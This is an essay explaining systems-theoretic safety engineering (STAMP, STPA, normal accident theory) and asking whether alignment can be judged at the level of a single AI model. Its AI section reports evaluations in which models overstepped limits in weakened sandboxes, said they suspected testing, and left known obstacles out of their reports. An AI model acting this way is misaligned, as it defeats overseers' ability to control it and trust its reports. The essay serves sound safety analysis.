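# Systems-theoretic safety engineering and the alignment of individual AI models

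## The claim that safety belongs to the system, and the ideas it rests on

Systems-theoretic safety engineering is an approach to preventing accidents in aircraft, chemical plants, hospitals and other complex systems. Its central claim is that safety is a property of the whole system, including its people and organisations, and of how it is controlled, and that inspecting the parts one at a time cannot show whether the system is safe. The approach grew out of American missile and aerospace work in the 1950s. Its best-known proponent today is Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

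The 1999 crash of the Mars Polar Lander illustrates the claim. In the accepted explanation, which Leveson (2011) retells in *Engineering a Safer World*, the landing legs unfolded during the descent and their sensors gave off spurious signals, as such mechanisms normally do. Following the specification, the engineers had written the onboard software to treat these signals as a sign of touchdown, so it shut off the descent engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs worked and the software met its requirements, but the designers had not thought through how the two would interact.

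Companies that build AI models commonly treat alignment as a property of a single model, which is aligned if it does roughly what its makers and users want. If a part can meet its specification while the system around it does harm, we learn less about safety from judging the model alone than it seems, and some safety engineers doubt that the model is the right thing to judge. Their doubt comes from dissatisfaction with an older, intuitive account of how accidents happen.

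### Accidents as chains of events

In the older view, an accident is the end of a chain of events, each causing the next, that starts with a broken part or a careless person. Leveson illustrates this with a pressurised metal tank. Moisture reaches the metal, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts under its normal working pressure, and the fragments injure people nearby. An engineer can prevent the accident by breaking the chain at any link, such as by coating the metal, making it thicker, fitting a diaphragm that gives way before the tank does, lowering the pressure as the tank ages, or hanging mesh screens to catch the fragments.

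Several standard methods follow from this picture. In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers list every component, ask how each could fail, and trace the effect of each failure up to the whole system. In fault tree analysis, they start from one unwanted event and work down through the combinations of failures that could produce it, linking them with "and" and "or". According to Leveson's *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003), engineers first developed fault trees for complicated programmes such as the Minuteman nuclear missile. Redundancy, such as a second pump beside the first, is the most common remedy for the weaknesses that either method finds. The nuclear industry extended it into defence in depth, which uses several barriers that are supposed to fail independently.

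The calculated chance of an accident depends heavily on whether the safety barriers fail independently. In an invented example, a dangerous disturbance arises in one year out of 100, the shutdown system fails on one demand in 1,000, and the containment fails one time in 100. If the three are independent, the yearly chance of a release is 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.01, or one in ten million. If whatever disables the shutdown system also cracks the containment, the last factor becomes 1 and the chance rises a hundredfold, to one in 100,000, even though each barrier on its own is as reliable as before.

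Leveson accepts that these methods work within limits. She credits them with success in commercial aviation, where engineers set a reliability target for each component and modify designs after each accident. She attributes this success to airliner designs changing slowly, so lessons from one accident still apply to the next aircraft.

She objects to the chain itself because somebody has to choose where it begins. In June 1972 a cargo door opened in flight on an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the cabin floor collapsed, damaging the control cables that ran through it, and the pilot was able to land only because he had taught himself to steer with the engines. Government investigators and engineers at the subcontractor that had designed the fuselage recommended changes to the aircraft. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the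 door and looked for a way to stop handlers from forcing it. In March 1974 the cargo door of a full Turkish Airlines DC-10 opened near Paris, and 346 people died. The American regulator ordered changes that removed the hazard only after this second accident.

The case shows how easily an investigation stops at a person, and the harm that can follow. But it is a single case, which Leveson picked to make her point, and it does not prove that thinking in causal chains necessarily misleads, because a longer chain would have reached the door's design.

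### What software changed

The older methods have more trouble accounting for a chemical accident in England that Leveson describes in the white paper. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of cooling water into the condenser that removed the heat. The programmers had been told that if a fault appeared anywhere in the plant, the program should leave every control as it was and sound an alarm. The computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. By coincidence, catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. The program sounded the alarm and held the water at its low initial rate. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted, and the contents were released into the atmosphere.

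The gearbox's low oil was arguably a fault, but the plant detected it and it hurt nobody. An engineer who checked how each component might break would have missed the accident, because the computer did exactly what the programmers had been asked to make it do.

The argument depends largely on the meaning of *failure*. Leveson uses the word strictly, for a component that does not do what its requirements specify. A critic may prefer to count the bad instruction as a failure too, and can then say that something failed in every accident. But the usual remedy of making components more reliable no longer follows, because a more reliable computer would still have held the water valve in the wrong position.

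Software also undermines redundancy. Two pumps seldom wear out in the same hour, but two copies of a program contain the same design errors and fail on the same input, so the second copy offers no protection against those errors. For the same reason, multiplying small failure probabilities is no longer justified, and Leveson reports that this slowed the introduction of computers into nuclear plants. Physical constraints limit how complicated a mechanical device can become, whereas a programmer can easily write something with more possible states than anyone can test or understand. Leveson defines complexity as "intellectual unmanageability". She also estimates that products now reach the market in two or three years, compared with an average of thirty in the past, which leaves less time to learn from accidents with the previous design. Operators now often supervise automatic systems instead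 of working the controls themselves, and they make new kinds of mistakes, such as misjudging which mode a system is in.

### Losses, hazards and the other terms

A rented flat might have an old gas heater that draws air for its flame from the living room, which has a vent in the wall. If the tenant tapes over the vent in winter to keep out the draught, the flame runs short of air and begins to give off carbon monoxide.

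A *loss* is an outcome that the people with a stake in the system will not accept. Here the loss is the tenant's death, but the term also covers damaged property, pollution or a failed mission.

A *hazard* is a system state that, in the worst environmental conditions, leads to a loss. Carbon monoxide in the living room is a hazard. If the tenant is away for the weekend, no loss occurs, and engineers call the event an incident. The definition excludes states that the system must be in to do its job. Leveson does not count flying as a hazard for air traffic control, even though an aircraft in the air can crash, but she does count two aircraft being closer together than the minimum separation. By the same reasoning, the lit flame is not a hazard.

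A *component* is any part of the system, including the tenant, the landlord and the firm that services the heater as well as the burner and the vent. In an AI service, the components include the model, the filters around it, the people who review its work and the companies involved.

*Reliability* is the probability that a thing meets its specified requirements over a given time and under given conditions. The heater is reliable because it lights every time the tenant turns the knob, but in that room it is deadly. A heater that fails to light on most evenings is unreliable, but it can't poison anyone while it is off. Making a system safer can even make it less reliable. For example, a sensor that cuts off the gas at the faintest trace of carbon monoxide protects the tenant but makes the heating less reliable.

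The *system boundary* is the line an analyst draws between the system and its surroundings. A manufacturer who draws it around the heater treats the vent as somebody else's concern. A landlord who draws it around the flat includes the vent, and can replace the heater with one that takes its air from outdoors. No single boundary is correct, but Leveson advises including the conditions that the designer has some power to change.

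An *accident model*, finally, is a set of assumptions about how accidents happen, and every investigator uses one, knowingly or not. An investigator who thinks of an accident as a chain of events will write that the tenant blocked the vent, and the landlord will put up a warning notice. An investigator with a different model will ask why the room was so cold, whether anyone had told the tenant what the vent was for, and who had allowed that type of heater in a living room.

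### A model, a product and what "aligned" means

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, fixed by training, that a computer uses to turn one piece of text into another. To make the product that customers buy, the developer adds standing instructions, tools such as web search, filters that screen requests and answers, monitoring, and rules about who may use it.

Anthropic's Claude models illustrate the difference. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos goes to organisations that apply for it. When Fable's filters block a request, another model answers instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting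 and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The first version of this arrangement dates from June, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that its safeguards triggered in under 5 per cent of sessions on average. The same model is therefore used in two products with different hazards, and a person who uses only Fable 5.2 may receive answers from three models.

Laboratories ordinarily use "alignment" to mean a property of the model. An aligned model pursues what its developers and users intend and stays within the limits they set, even when it has no sign that anyone is watching. Writers disagree over whether the standard should be people's intentions or their deeper values. Alignment is separate from capability, since a very capable model may be badly aligned and a weak one may be harmless only because it is weak.

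Developers train for alignment in stages. They first adjust the model's parameters until it predicts the next word well across a very large body of text, which makes it fluent but doesn't give it any particular standard of conduct. People, or other models using written guidelines, then score its answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

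Testing consists largely of putting the finished model into staged situations and counting how often it misbehaves. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened test environment, where most of the tasks had no solution within the limits. The model overstepped the limits in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5. Outside bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute and the evaluation group METR, tested the model before release. Anthropic also studies the model's internal workings and reads transcripts of its use inside the company.

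Figures like these are useful for comparing one model with the next. The tests deliberately isolate the model by weakening the protections that would surround it in service, so the figures do not measure how often harm would occur in use. The new models were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to say they suspected they were being tested, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

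Laboratories publish such results in a *system card*, which accompanies a model's release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 puts the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low rather than very low". Anthropic explains the change by saying it became less certain after recent disclosures about how its models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The rating for version 5.2, two months later, was also low. OpenAI also reports its judgements by named model. According to its card, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but more often left known obstacles out of reports on their work.

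The reasoning behind these ratings covers more than the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the system card refers to, argues through numbered claims. Some concern the model, such as the claim that severe, pervasive and so far unknown misalignment is very unlikely. Others concern the company's precautions, such as the claim that catastrophic harm from the misalignment it already knows of is likely to be mitigated, and the supporting material covers monitoring, security and code review. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) presents model alignment as one layer alongside closed test environments, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Both companies therefore already reason about systems to some extent. But the rating is still published under a model's name, and a reader who sees only the rating cannot tell how much of it depends on the model and how much on the precautions.

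### Three schools, and their arrival in AI

Most of the case against judging parts in isolation comes from three bodies of work. Leveson's systems theory, which she set out in full in 2011 around an accident model called STAMP, traces losses to inadequate control over a system's behaviour. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems that have complex interactions between their parts and little slack between steps. Resilience engineering, which took shape as a named field with a 2006 volume edited by Erik Hollnagel, David Woods and Leveson, studies how people keep a system working as conditions change, and how that ability wears away. The schools overlap, as Leveson's part in that volume shows, but they disagree about a good deal.

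Writers were applying these ideas to AI by 2020 at the latest. That year, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe argued that technical components alone cannot explain accidents with AI systems. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, went through seven of Leveson's lessons and asked what each would require of people who build or govern AI. He complained that research called AI safety had concentrated on the inside of the model, meaning its objective, data and parameters.

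Dobbe's example is software that forecasts where crime will occur. Researchers had proposed ways to measure and reduce bias in the forecasts. But officers still decide whom to stop, and where a force already polices some districts too heavily, their discretion leads to more arrests there. Developers then train the next version on records that include those arrests, so correcting the model's output doesn't end the feedback loop. If the analyst treats the police force as part of the system along with the software, the discrimination becomes a hazard that the designers must deal with.

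Dobbe finished the chapter in January 2022. His other main cases, a driver-assistance feature and a Dutch scheme for detecting benefit fraud, were also systems with one purpose. The method requires its users to name the losses and hazards before they design anything, which is much easier for a fraud detector than for a model that other companies will build into services its developer doesn't know about.

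## Safety as control: STAMP and its hazard analysis method

Leveson's alternative to the chain of events comes from control engineering. In her account, an accident happens because nothing kept the system's behaviour within the limits that safety requires, which she calls *safety constraints*. For example, two aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart, and cooling water must flow whenever catalyst enters the reactor. She named the model STAMP, for Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. Its three main ideas are the safety constraints, a hierarchy of controllers that enforce them, and each controller's model of what it controls.

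### The control loop

A room thermostat shows how a single controller works. Somebody sets a *goal* of 20 degrees. A thermometer, the *sensor*, measures the air temperature and sends the reading to the thermostat as *feedback*. The thermostat uses the reading to update its *process model*, which holds little more than the current temperature, the set temperature and a rule about what heating does. If the room is too cold, the thermostat issues a *control action*, the command "heat on". A relay, the *actuator*, carries out the command by starting the heater. The room warms, the thermometer sends a higher reading, and the loop repeats until the thermostat switches the heater off.

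According to Leveson, any controller needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe the result and a model of the process. In STAMP, the safety constraints serve as the goal. The four conditions are the same whether the controller is a program, a pilot or a manager, though an air traffic controller's model has far more variables than a thermostat's.

If the sun shines on the thermometer, the thermostat's model will show a warm room when the room is cold, and the heater will stay off even though every part works. In a column for Communications of the ACM, Leveson calls an incorrect process model the most common cause of accidents that stem from unsafe control. Her examples include a pilot who does not realise that the aircraft has stalled and so does nothing to recover, and a driver who brakes too late because he has not seen the pedestrian.

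The loss of the Mars lander fits this account too. Thomas (2024), an engineer at MIT who works with Leveson, treats the spurious touchdown signals as false feedback that gave the computer a wrong process model.

Operators cannot always override software that has an incorrect model of the system's state. Leveson's *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering* describes an Airbus A320 that landed on a wet runway at Warsaw. Its software prevented pilots from using reverse thrust, which slows the aircraft, while it was in the air. Partly because the tyres slid on the water, the software still had the aircraft recorded as airborne after it landed. The pilots knew they had landed and commanded reverse thrust, but the software blocked the command, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway into a small hill.

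### Where control goes wrong

Leveson reasons that an accident happens either because a controller did not enforce a constraint or because it gave the right commands and something below it did not carry them out. A controller can fail in four ways. It may withhold a command that safety requires; give an unsafe one; give a suitable one too early, too late or out of order; or stop it too soon or continue it too long.

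To explain why, an analyst checks each part of the control loop. Sometimes the instructions from a higher level are wrong. In 1994 two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. The fighter pilots had a list of aircraft types that required them to switch their radios to an older mode. The list left out the Black Hawk, so the helicopter crews could not hear them.

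A procedure that was correct when it was designed can become wrong when conditions change. Designers of early pacemakers assumed that the patient would be an adult lying quietly in a doctor's office while the doctor programmed the device. When doctors later began to use pacemakers in children, the safety analysis no longer held.

Two controllers may also act on the same process. In July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after the onboard collision-avoidance system and the air traffic controller gave pilots conflicting instructions.

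Developers also have process models, including models of their own work. A typing error in the data loaded into the guidance computer caused the loss of a Titan rocket and the Milstar satellite it carried. Nobody had tested the software with the real data, because each group of developers thought another group was doing it.

### From the legislature to the machine

The people and computers that directly control a system are themselves controlled. Leveson calls the whole arrangement the *safety control structure* and draws it as a stack of control loops, with commands going down and feedback going up. The table simplifies her diagram of a regulated American industry in operation.

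| Controller | Passes down | Receives back |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Laws | Government reports, hearings, lobbying, news of accidents |
| Regulator | Regulations, standards, certificates, penalties | Incident and maintenance reports, whistleblowers' complaints |
| Company management | Safety policy, standards, money and staff | Operations reports |
| Operations management | Work instructions | Problem reports, audits, requests for changes |
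| Operator | Commands to the machine's computer | Displays and alarms |
| Computer | Signals to motors and valves | Sensor readings |

A second hierarchy, for design and manufacture, runs alongside this one. An aircraft manufacturer has to tell airlines what it assumed about how they would fly and maintain the aircraft, and they have to report back on how the aircraft performs.

Controllers at every level need a process model. The manager of an oil refinery needs to know the state of its safety equipment and how well the staff follow the rules. The head of the parent company needs a less detailed picture that covers every site. Feedback takes time to arrive. In the Ontario water supply, which Leveson analysed after bacteria contaminated it, a local utility can quickly measure the chlorine left in the water, while laboratory tests of water samples are more accurate but slower. At the top of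 the hierarchy, standards can take years to change.

Under Leveson's idea of control, a company can set objectives and leave people free to choose how to meet them, provided that it still checks the results. It doesn't need a rigid chain of command. She notes that the reports on the Milstar loss and on two Mars missions all criticised a poor transition from close oversight to looser management. She doesn't insist on government regulation, and would prefer companies to take responsibility themselves.

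In this account, safety is an emergent property, arising from how a system's parts interact. Leveson still counts component failure as a possible cause of an accident, but expects investigators to also ask why the controls against that failure did not work.

### A worked example: the train door

STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, is the method engineers use to apply STAMP before anything has gone wrong. Leveson's 2011 book divides it into two steps, which begin after the preparatory work is done. Later descriptions, such as *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023), divide it into four steps, in which the analyst identifies losses and hazards, draws the control structure, lists the unsafe control actions, and works out the scenarios that could produce them.

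Leveson uses an automatic door to explain why the analysis has to begin with the whole system. In a building, the door should open whenever someone tries to open it, since there may be a fire, but on a moving train the same behaviour could kill someone.

**Losses and hazards.** In Leveson's train door example, the loss is the death or injury of a passenger or staff member. She names three hazards for the whole train: closing doors may hit someone, someone may fall from a train that is moving or stopped out of line with the platform, and people may be unable to escape a dangerous compartment. She refines these into hazards for the door, such as opening while the train is moving, closing while someone is in the doorway, and failing to open for an evacuation between stations.

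**Control structure.** Suppose the driver presses buttons to request that the doors open or close. A door controller, a small computer, receives the request and commands an electric motor that moves the doors. The controller gets feedback from a speed sensor, a detector that recognises the platform, a switch that registers whether the doors are shut, and a beam across the doorway. A lamp in the cab shows the driver whether the doors are closed. The railway company, which writes the operating rules, and the regulator are above the driver in the control structure.

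**Unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analyst asks when it would be hazardous under each of the four headings. Leveson's table is for a power switch that should cut the current when someone opens a cover. The entries below apply her headings to the door.

| Command | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Train has stopped in a tunnel and the carriage is filling with smoke | Train is moving, or has stopped away from the platform with no emergency | Before the train has come to a halt | Motor stops before the gap is wide enough for people to get out |
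| Close | Train is about to leave with its doors open | Someone is in the doorway | After the train has begun to move | Motor stops before the doors are shut, or keeps pushing against a trapped passenger |

The table omits faults that create no hazard. If the doors stay shut at a station where nobody is in danger, for example, passengers are only annoyed. Each entry also depends on context, since an "open" command is dangerous in one place and necessary in another.

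The analyst now looks for loss scenarios, which describe how each unsafe command could come about. Suppose the speed sensor counts the turns of a wheel. On a wet morning the driver brakes for a station, the wheels lock, and the train slides along the platform. The sensor reads zero, so the controller's process model changes to "stopped". The driver has already pressed the button, as drivers on that line usually do to save a few seconds. The controller opens the doors, and a passenger leaning on them falls between the train and the platform, even though the sensor, the controller and the motor have all met their specifications.

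An experienced engineer drawing a fault tree might also think of sliding wheels, but would be looking for failed parts, and no part has failed here.

Leveson's general constraint is that the doors can open only after the train has stopped in line with the platform, unless there is an emergency. Based on the scenario, the designers could require the controller to keep the doors shut unless two measurements, at least one of them independent of the wheels, both show that the train is stationary. If the measurements disagreed or one was missing, the controller would have to treat the train as moving.

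In a footnote to her power switch example, Leveson rejects the wording that the power must be off "when the door is open", because the controller may not know whether the door is open. She instead requires the power to be off whenever the door is not closed, which also covers the case where the door's position is unknown.

Under the new constraint, the controller will keep people in if the train has stopped in a smoky tunnel and the two measurements disagree. Leveson points out this conflict between keeping doors shut away from platforms and letting people out in an emergency, and she wants designers to find it early, while they still have choices. They might fit a handle that staff can pull to open the doors, which would add a new control action with its own row in the table.

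Her example of a robot for inspecting the Space Shuttle's heat tiles follows this cycle. The robot might topple when it extended its arm, so the designers considered adding stabiliser legs. The legs created another hazard, because the robot might drive off with them extended and damage nearby equipment. The design then needed two more constraints, one to keep the arm retracted until the legs were extended and one to keep the robot still until the legs were retracted.

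### Running the analysis backwards

After an accident, investigators can apply the same ideas using Leveson's CAST method (Causal Analysis based on System Theory). They begin with the loss and the events just before it, identify the hazard and the constraint that should have prevented it, and draw the control structure at the time. They then work upwards from the physical process, asking at each level what the controller was responsible for, what it knew, and why its actions seemed reasonable.

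Investigators of the passenger's fall would start with the wrong speed in the controller's model. They would then ask why the designers chose a wheel sensor, whether earlier trains had opened their doors while sliding, and whether the company had any way of hearing about it if drivers noticed. They would also look at the timetable that made drivers press the button early and what the regulator had asked the manufacturer to show.

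Leveson uses the case of the painkiller Vioxx to show how STAMP can change safety recommendations. After the drug, which had harmed patients, was withdrawn, an expert report and a new American law both concentrated on the drug regulator. A STAMP analysis produced recommendations for nearly every body involved, including the manufacturers and the doctors. Leveson's colleague Matthieu Couturier then simulated the legal changes and concluded that most would help, but that a few might do harm and that the pressures that had weakened the old controls would remain.

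Leveson's own group carried out the analysis, and a longer list of recommendations is not necessarily better. A simulation also depends on its builder's assumptions.

### Does it find more?

In 2011 Leveson acknowledged that researchers had made few formal comparisons between STPA and older methods. She described three projects, each on a single system.

Engineers on the American missile defence system used STPA to look for ways an interceptor might launch by accident. Each part of the system already had its own safety programme. The engineers found routes to an accidental launch that the earlier analyses had missed, including some in which every component worked as specified. No second team worked in parallel, so the comparison depends on how thorough the earlier analyses were.

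In the closest thing to a direct test of STPA, engineers from the Japanese space agency, JAXA, and from MIT used it to analyse an unmanned craft that carries cargo to the International Space Station. JAXA had already analysed the craft with fault trees under NASA's standards, and NASA had reviewed the results. The team using STPA found every cause in the fault trees and some others, mostly involving software and human error. But the people running the comparison included colleagues of Leveson, the method's inventor, and she does not describe any steps to stop the team from drawing on the fault trees.

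In a third project, Leveson's group used STPA to analyse NASA's plan for a new safety authority after the loss of the shuttle *Columbia*. They found all the risks on NASA's own list and others that looked equally serious. Leveson concedes that NASA's analysts may have considered and rejected the additional risks.

Leveson's later claims are much stronger. Her slides *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering* report that hundreds of evaluations, some of them controlled, all favoured STPA. They also report that STPA took orders of magnitude less effort in every evaluation that measured it. The slides do not describe how those studies were designed, and because no result was unfavourable or mixed, the comparisons may have been run or reported selectively.

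The usual measure, the number of accident scenarios a method finds, also favours STPA. A presentation on the website of INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers, sorts scenarios by whether they involve a failure and whether they are unsafe. It shows failure modes and effects analysis covering failures that cause no danger, STPA covering dangers that involve no failure, and several methods covering the overlap. A method that includes more kinds of scenario will nearly always score higher on this measure. A fairer trial would give teams using different methods the design of a system that later had an accident, without telling them about the accident, and see which teams foresaw it. Leveson reports in *Applying Systems Thinking to Safety Requirements* that STPA has sometimes found real accidents that older techniques missed, but she names no cases.

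The evidence therefore gives good reason to think STPA finds hazards that component-by-component methods miss, especially in software and in how people work with it. It does not show how many of the extra hazards matter, or whether organisations that use STPA have fewer accidents.

### Objections to STPA

The quality of an STPA depends on the analyst. Leveson acknowledges that no tool exists for identifying hazards and that the task requires expertise and subjective judgement. But she argues that fault trees rely on the analyst even more, because the model of the system exists only in the analyst's head, whereas STPA puts the control structure on paper where others can correct it. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal way to write scenarios, partly to help newcomers who get stuck. In an introductory tutorial, Thomas (2024) tells newcomers that they will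 still need practice with a qualified instructor.

The cost of STPA is harder to settle. Harel (2026) argues in *STPD* that the number of possible unsafe control actions grows so fast with the size of a system that the analysis often becomes too expensive. Harel is a consultant proposing his own extension of STPA, but the number does grow quickly. Suppose the door controller's model has four variables, for the train's movement, the platform, the doorway and an emergency, and each can be "yes", "no" or "unknown". That gives 81 contexts for each command. With two commands and four headings, there are 648 cases to consider, and a fifth variable would triple the number.

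Analysts seldom list every case. They begin with a few broad commands and add detail only where a hazard requires it. The missile defence engineers reported that they could predict the size of the work, since they were finished once they had examined every control action. This answers the complaint that STPA has no stopping rule, but only for the table, because an analyst can always imagine another scenario behind an entry. The table also has no rows for controllers missing from the diagram. Thomas lists a way to review scenarios for completeness among the goals of his newer approach.

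Harel also objects that the method relies on engineers finding the hazards during design, even though modern systems keep changing afterwards. Leveson does ask analysts to consider how controls may weaken and to turn their assumptions into items for later audits. Harel goes further and wants the system itself to check those assumptions as it runs.

### The dispute over probabilities

STPA does not estimate the probability of an accident, and Leveson thinks it shouldn't. In *probabilistic risk assessment*, which is common in nuclear engineering and other fields, analysts assign a probability to each event in a chain and combine these into an overall probability of loss. Leveson objects, among other things, to the assumption that barriers fail independently.

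The chemical plant in Bhopal, India, that released toxic gas had a scrubber, a flare tower, water spouts and a refrigeration unit, among other protections, and all of these were out of operation at the same time. Leveson blames management and engineering decisions that affected them all.

She also argues that such assessments leave out design errors. A US Air Force system had a relief valve and a backup that the operator was to open if the first one stuck. The operator commanded the first valve to open, and an indicator light came on. But the light showed only that power had reached the valve, which was still closed. The operator therefore did not open the backup, and the system exploded. The risk assessment had correctly given a low probability to both valves failing together but left out the wiring. Leveson says that an analyst who finds such an error should correct it rather than estimate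 its probability.

In her column for Communications of the ACM, she more bluntly urges engineers to stop pretending that such figures describe the real world. She reports that in virtually every accident she has studied, the system's assessment had ruled that accident out. According to her slides, two evaluations, in the 1980s and in 2002, found that results varied by three to four orders of magnitude.

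Defenders of probabilistic assessment reply that analysts can include shared causes in the calculation instead of assuming independence. Suppose each of two valves fails on one demand in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both valves fail on one demand in a million. If one failure in ten has a cause that disables both valves, both fail on about one demand in 10,000 (0.1 × 0.001). But the one-in-ten proportion is hard to know, and for a new design or a piece of software there may be no records to estimate it from.

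Leveson's experience with accident reports is weaker evidence than it appears, because she reads only about systems that had accidents. If 10,000 plants each had a true risk of one accident in 10,000 years, the industry could expect about one accident a year, and each investigator would find an assessment that had correctly called the accident very unlikely.

Some estimates, however, are too far off for chance to explain. Leveson cites the lithium-ion batteries of the Boeing 787, which were required to have a fire rate of 1E-9, or one in a billion flight hours, though her slide translates this as one in ten million. Two fires occurred in the first 50,000 hours, when the expected number was 0.00005 at the stricter rate and 0.005 at the looser one. The estimate was wrong at either rate, but it was specific enough to be proved wrong.

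Defenders also say that decision-makers should treat the number as one input among several and use it mainly to compare options. If the same team assesses two designs on the same assumptions, some of its errors will affect both results equally, so the ranking may be sound even if neither figure is accurate.

Leveson's alternative is to rank hazards by severity and by how easily designers can reduce them. For the tile robot, she thought severity and NASA's existing policy were enough to guide the early design, because nobody could yet know the likelihoods. If hazards remained at the end, the engineers would record them and somebody would have to decide whether to use the robot. That works for one machine with a manageable list of hazards. But a railway with money for either better door sensors or safer level crossings also needs some estimate of how often people die at train doors and at crossings,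 because people can die at both.

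## Normal accidents and resilience engineering

Leveson expects engineers who examine the whole system to find and remove most hazards. Charles Perrow, who studied the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania for the presidential commission that investigated it, was less hopeful. He concluded that in some kinds of system a serious accident will eventually happen, however hard people try to prevent it. His argument became known as normal accident theory.

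### Perrow's two dimensions

Perrow sorts systems by two properties. The first, *interactive complexity*, is the degree to which parts can affect one another outside the planned sequence of work. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one part of the process to warm another, so a failure in one can spread to the other. Other signs of interactive complexity are parts that sit close together or share a common connection, controls that interact, and instruments that give only indirect measurements. The opposite is a *linear* system, such as an assembly line, where a fault in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end.

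Perrow's book defines *tight coupling* to mean that there is "no slack or buffer or give between two items" (quoted in Hidden Cove's *When Accidents Are Normal*). In a tightly coupled system, work cannot wait, the steps have a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and the only buffers are those the designers put in.

Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article, combines the two properties in a chart. A simplified version looks like this:

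| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams | Nuclear plants, chemical plants |
| **Loose coupling** | Most manufacturing | Universities |

When part of a dam fails, engineers can easily understand the failure, but they can't stop it from bringing down the rest. A university has many unexpected interactions, but it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision.

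Perrow is concerned with the top right cell. There, two or more failures, each perhaps small, can combine in a way nobody anticipated, defeat the safeguards and spread before the operators understand them. He calls this a *system accident*. He describes such accidents as "normal" because the possibility is built into the system, though he considers them rare. Far more accidents begin with the failure of a single component, and he thinks those are preventable. He does not count the Bhopal gas release, the Chernobyl explosion or the loss of the shuttle *Challenger* as system accidents, because in each case designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes.

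### Three Mile Island

In a reactor like the one at Three Mile Island, high-pressure water carries heat away from the core, which holds the fuel. A tank called the pressurizer keeps the pressure steady and has a relief valve on top. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the main pumps stopped feeding water to the equipment that draws heat from the reactor at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979. The reactor shut itself down as designed. Pressure rose and the relief valve opened, but it then stuck open and cooling water escaped as steam.

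A light in the control room indicated that the valve was closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, the same flaw as in the Air Force system that Leveson describes. No instrument measured the water over the core, so the operators relied on the level in the pressurizer, which was high. Emergency pumps were forcing in more water, and the operators feared that the pressurizer would fill completely, which can damage the plant. They cut back the flow, as they had been trained to do. More than half the core melted. Perrow credits someone who arrived about two hours into the accident with the insight that saved the rest. The NRC estimates that the two million people nearby received an average dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, and it reports no detectable health effects.

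In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), Perrow counts four failures and explains why nobody could have prepared for the combination. Three of them had happened before, and the operators could easily have dealt with any one of them alone. Operators testified that the plant had one or two thousand valves and that they expected to find one or two in the wrong position from time to time. A plant with 1,000 valves has 499,500 pairs that could be wrong together and about 166 million groups of three. Operators trained only for accidents with one main cause, because nobody could have trained them for every combination of failures.

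The accident had a precedent, however. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency water. Their reactor was running at about 9 per cent of capacity, and they found the valve in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the reactors at both plants, wrote a memo suggesting that the company warn its other customers. The memo was still circulating inside the company when the core melted at Three Mile Island.

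Perrow replies that such warnings stand out only afterwards. Nuclear plants were sending the regulator about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and some experts at Babcock & Wilcox shared the operators' fear of overfilling the pressurizer. After the accident the company sent out new instructions, but these proved dangerous at another plant several months later, and the company moved back towards the old ones.

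This is good evidence that the operators could not have understood what was happening in time, but weaker evidence that the designers could not have helped them. An engineer at another utility had described nearly the same sequence on paper in 1977. The designers could also have made the light show the valve's actual position without foreseeing how four failures would combine.

The theory is hard to test because it predicts that system accidents will happen but not how often. In 1981 Perrow did forecast about sixteen more serious accidents or near accidents at American nuclear plants within five years, and he suggested that a catastrophe might be only five or ten years away. The NRC still describes Three Mile Island as the most serious accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power.

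### Why safeguards can make things worse

Redundancy can create new hazards, because a backup is also another part that can interact with the rest. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give the example of the Fermi reactor in Michigan. In 1966 a piece of zirconium added as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Redundancy can also encourage people to take risks. NASA's managers launched *Challenger* in cold weather partly because each joint had a second rubber seal, but the failure of the first seal led to the failure of the second.

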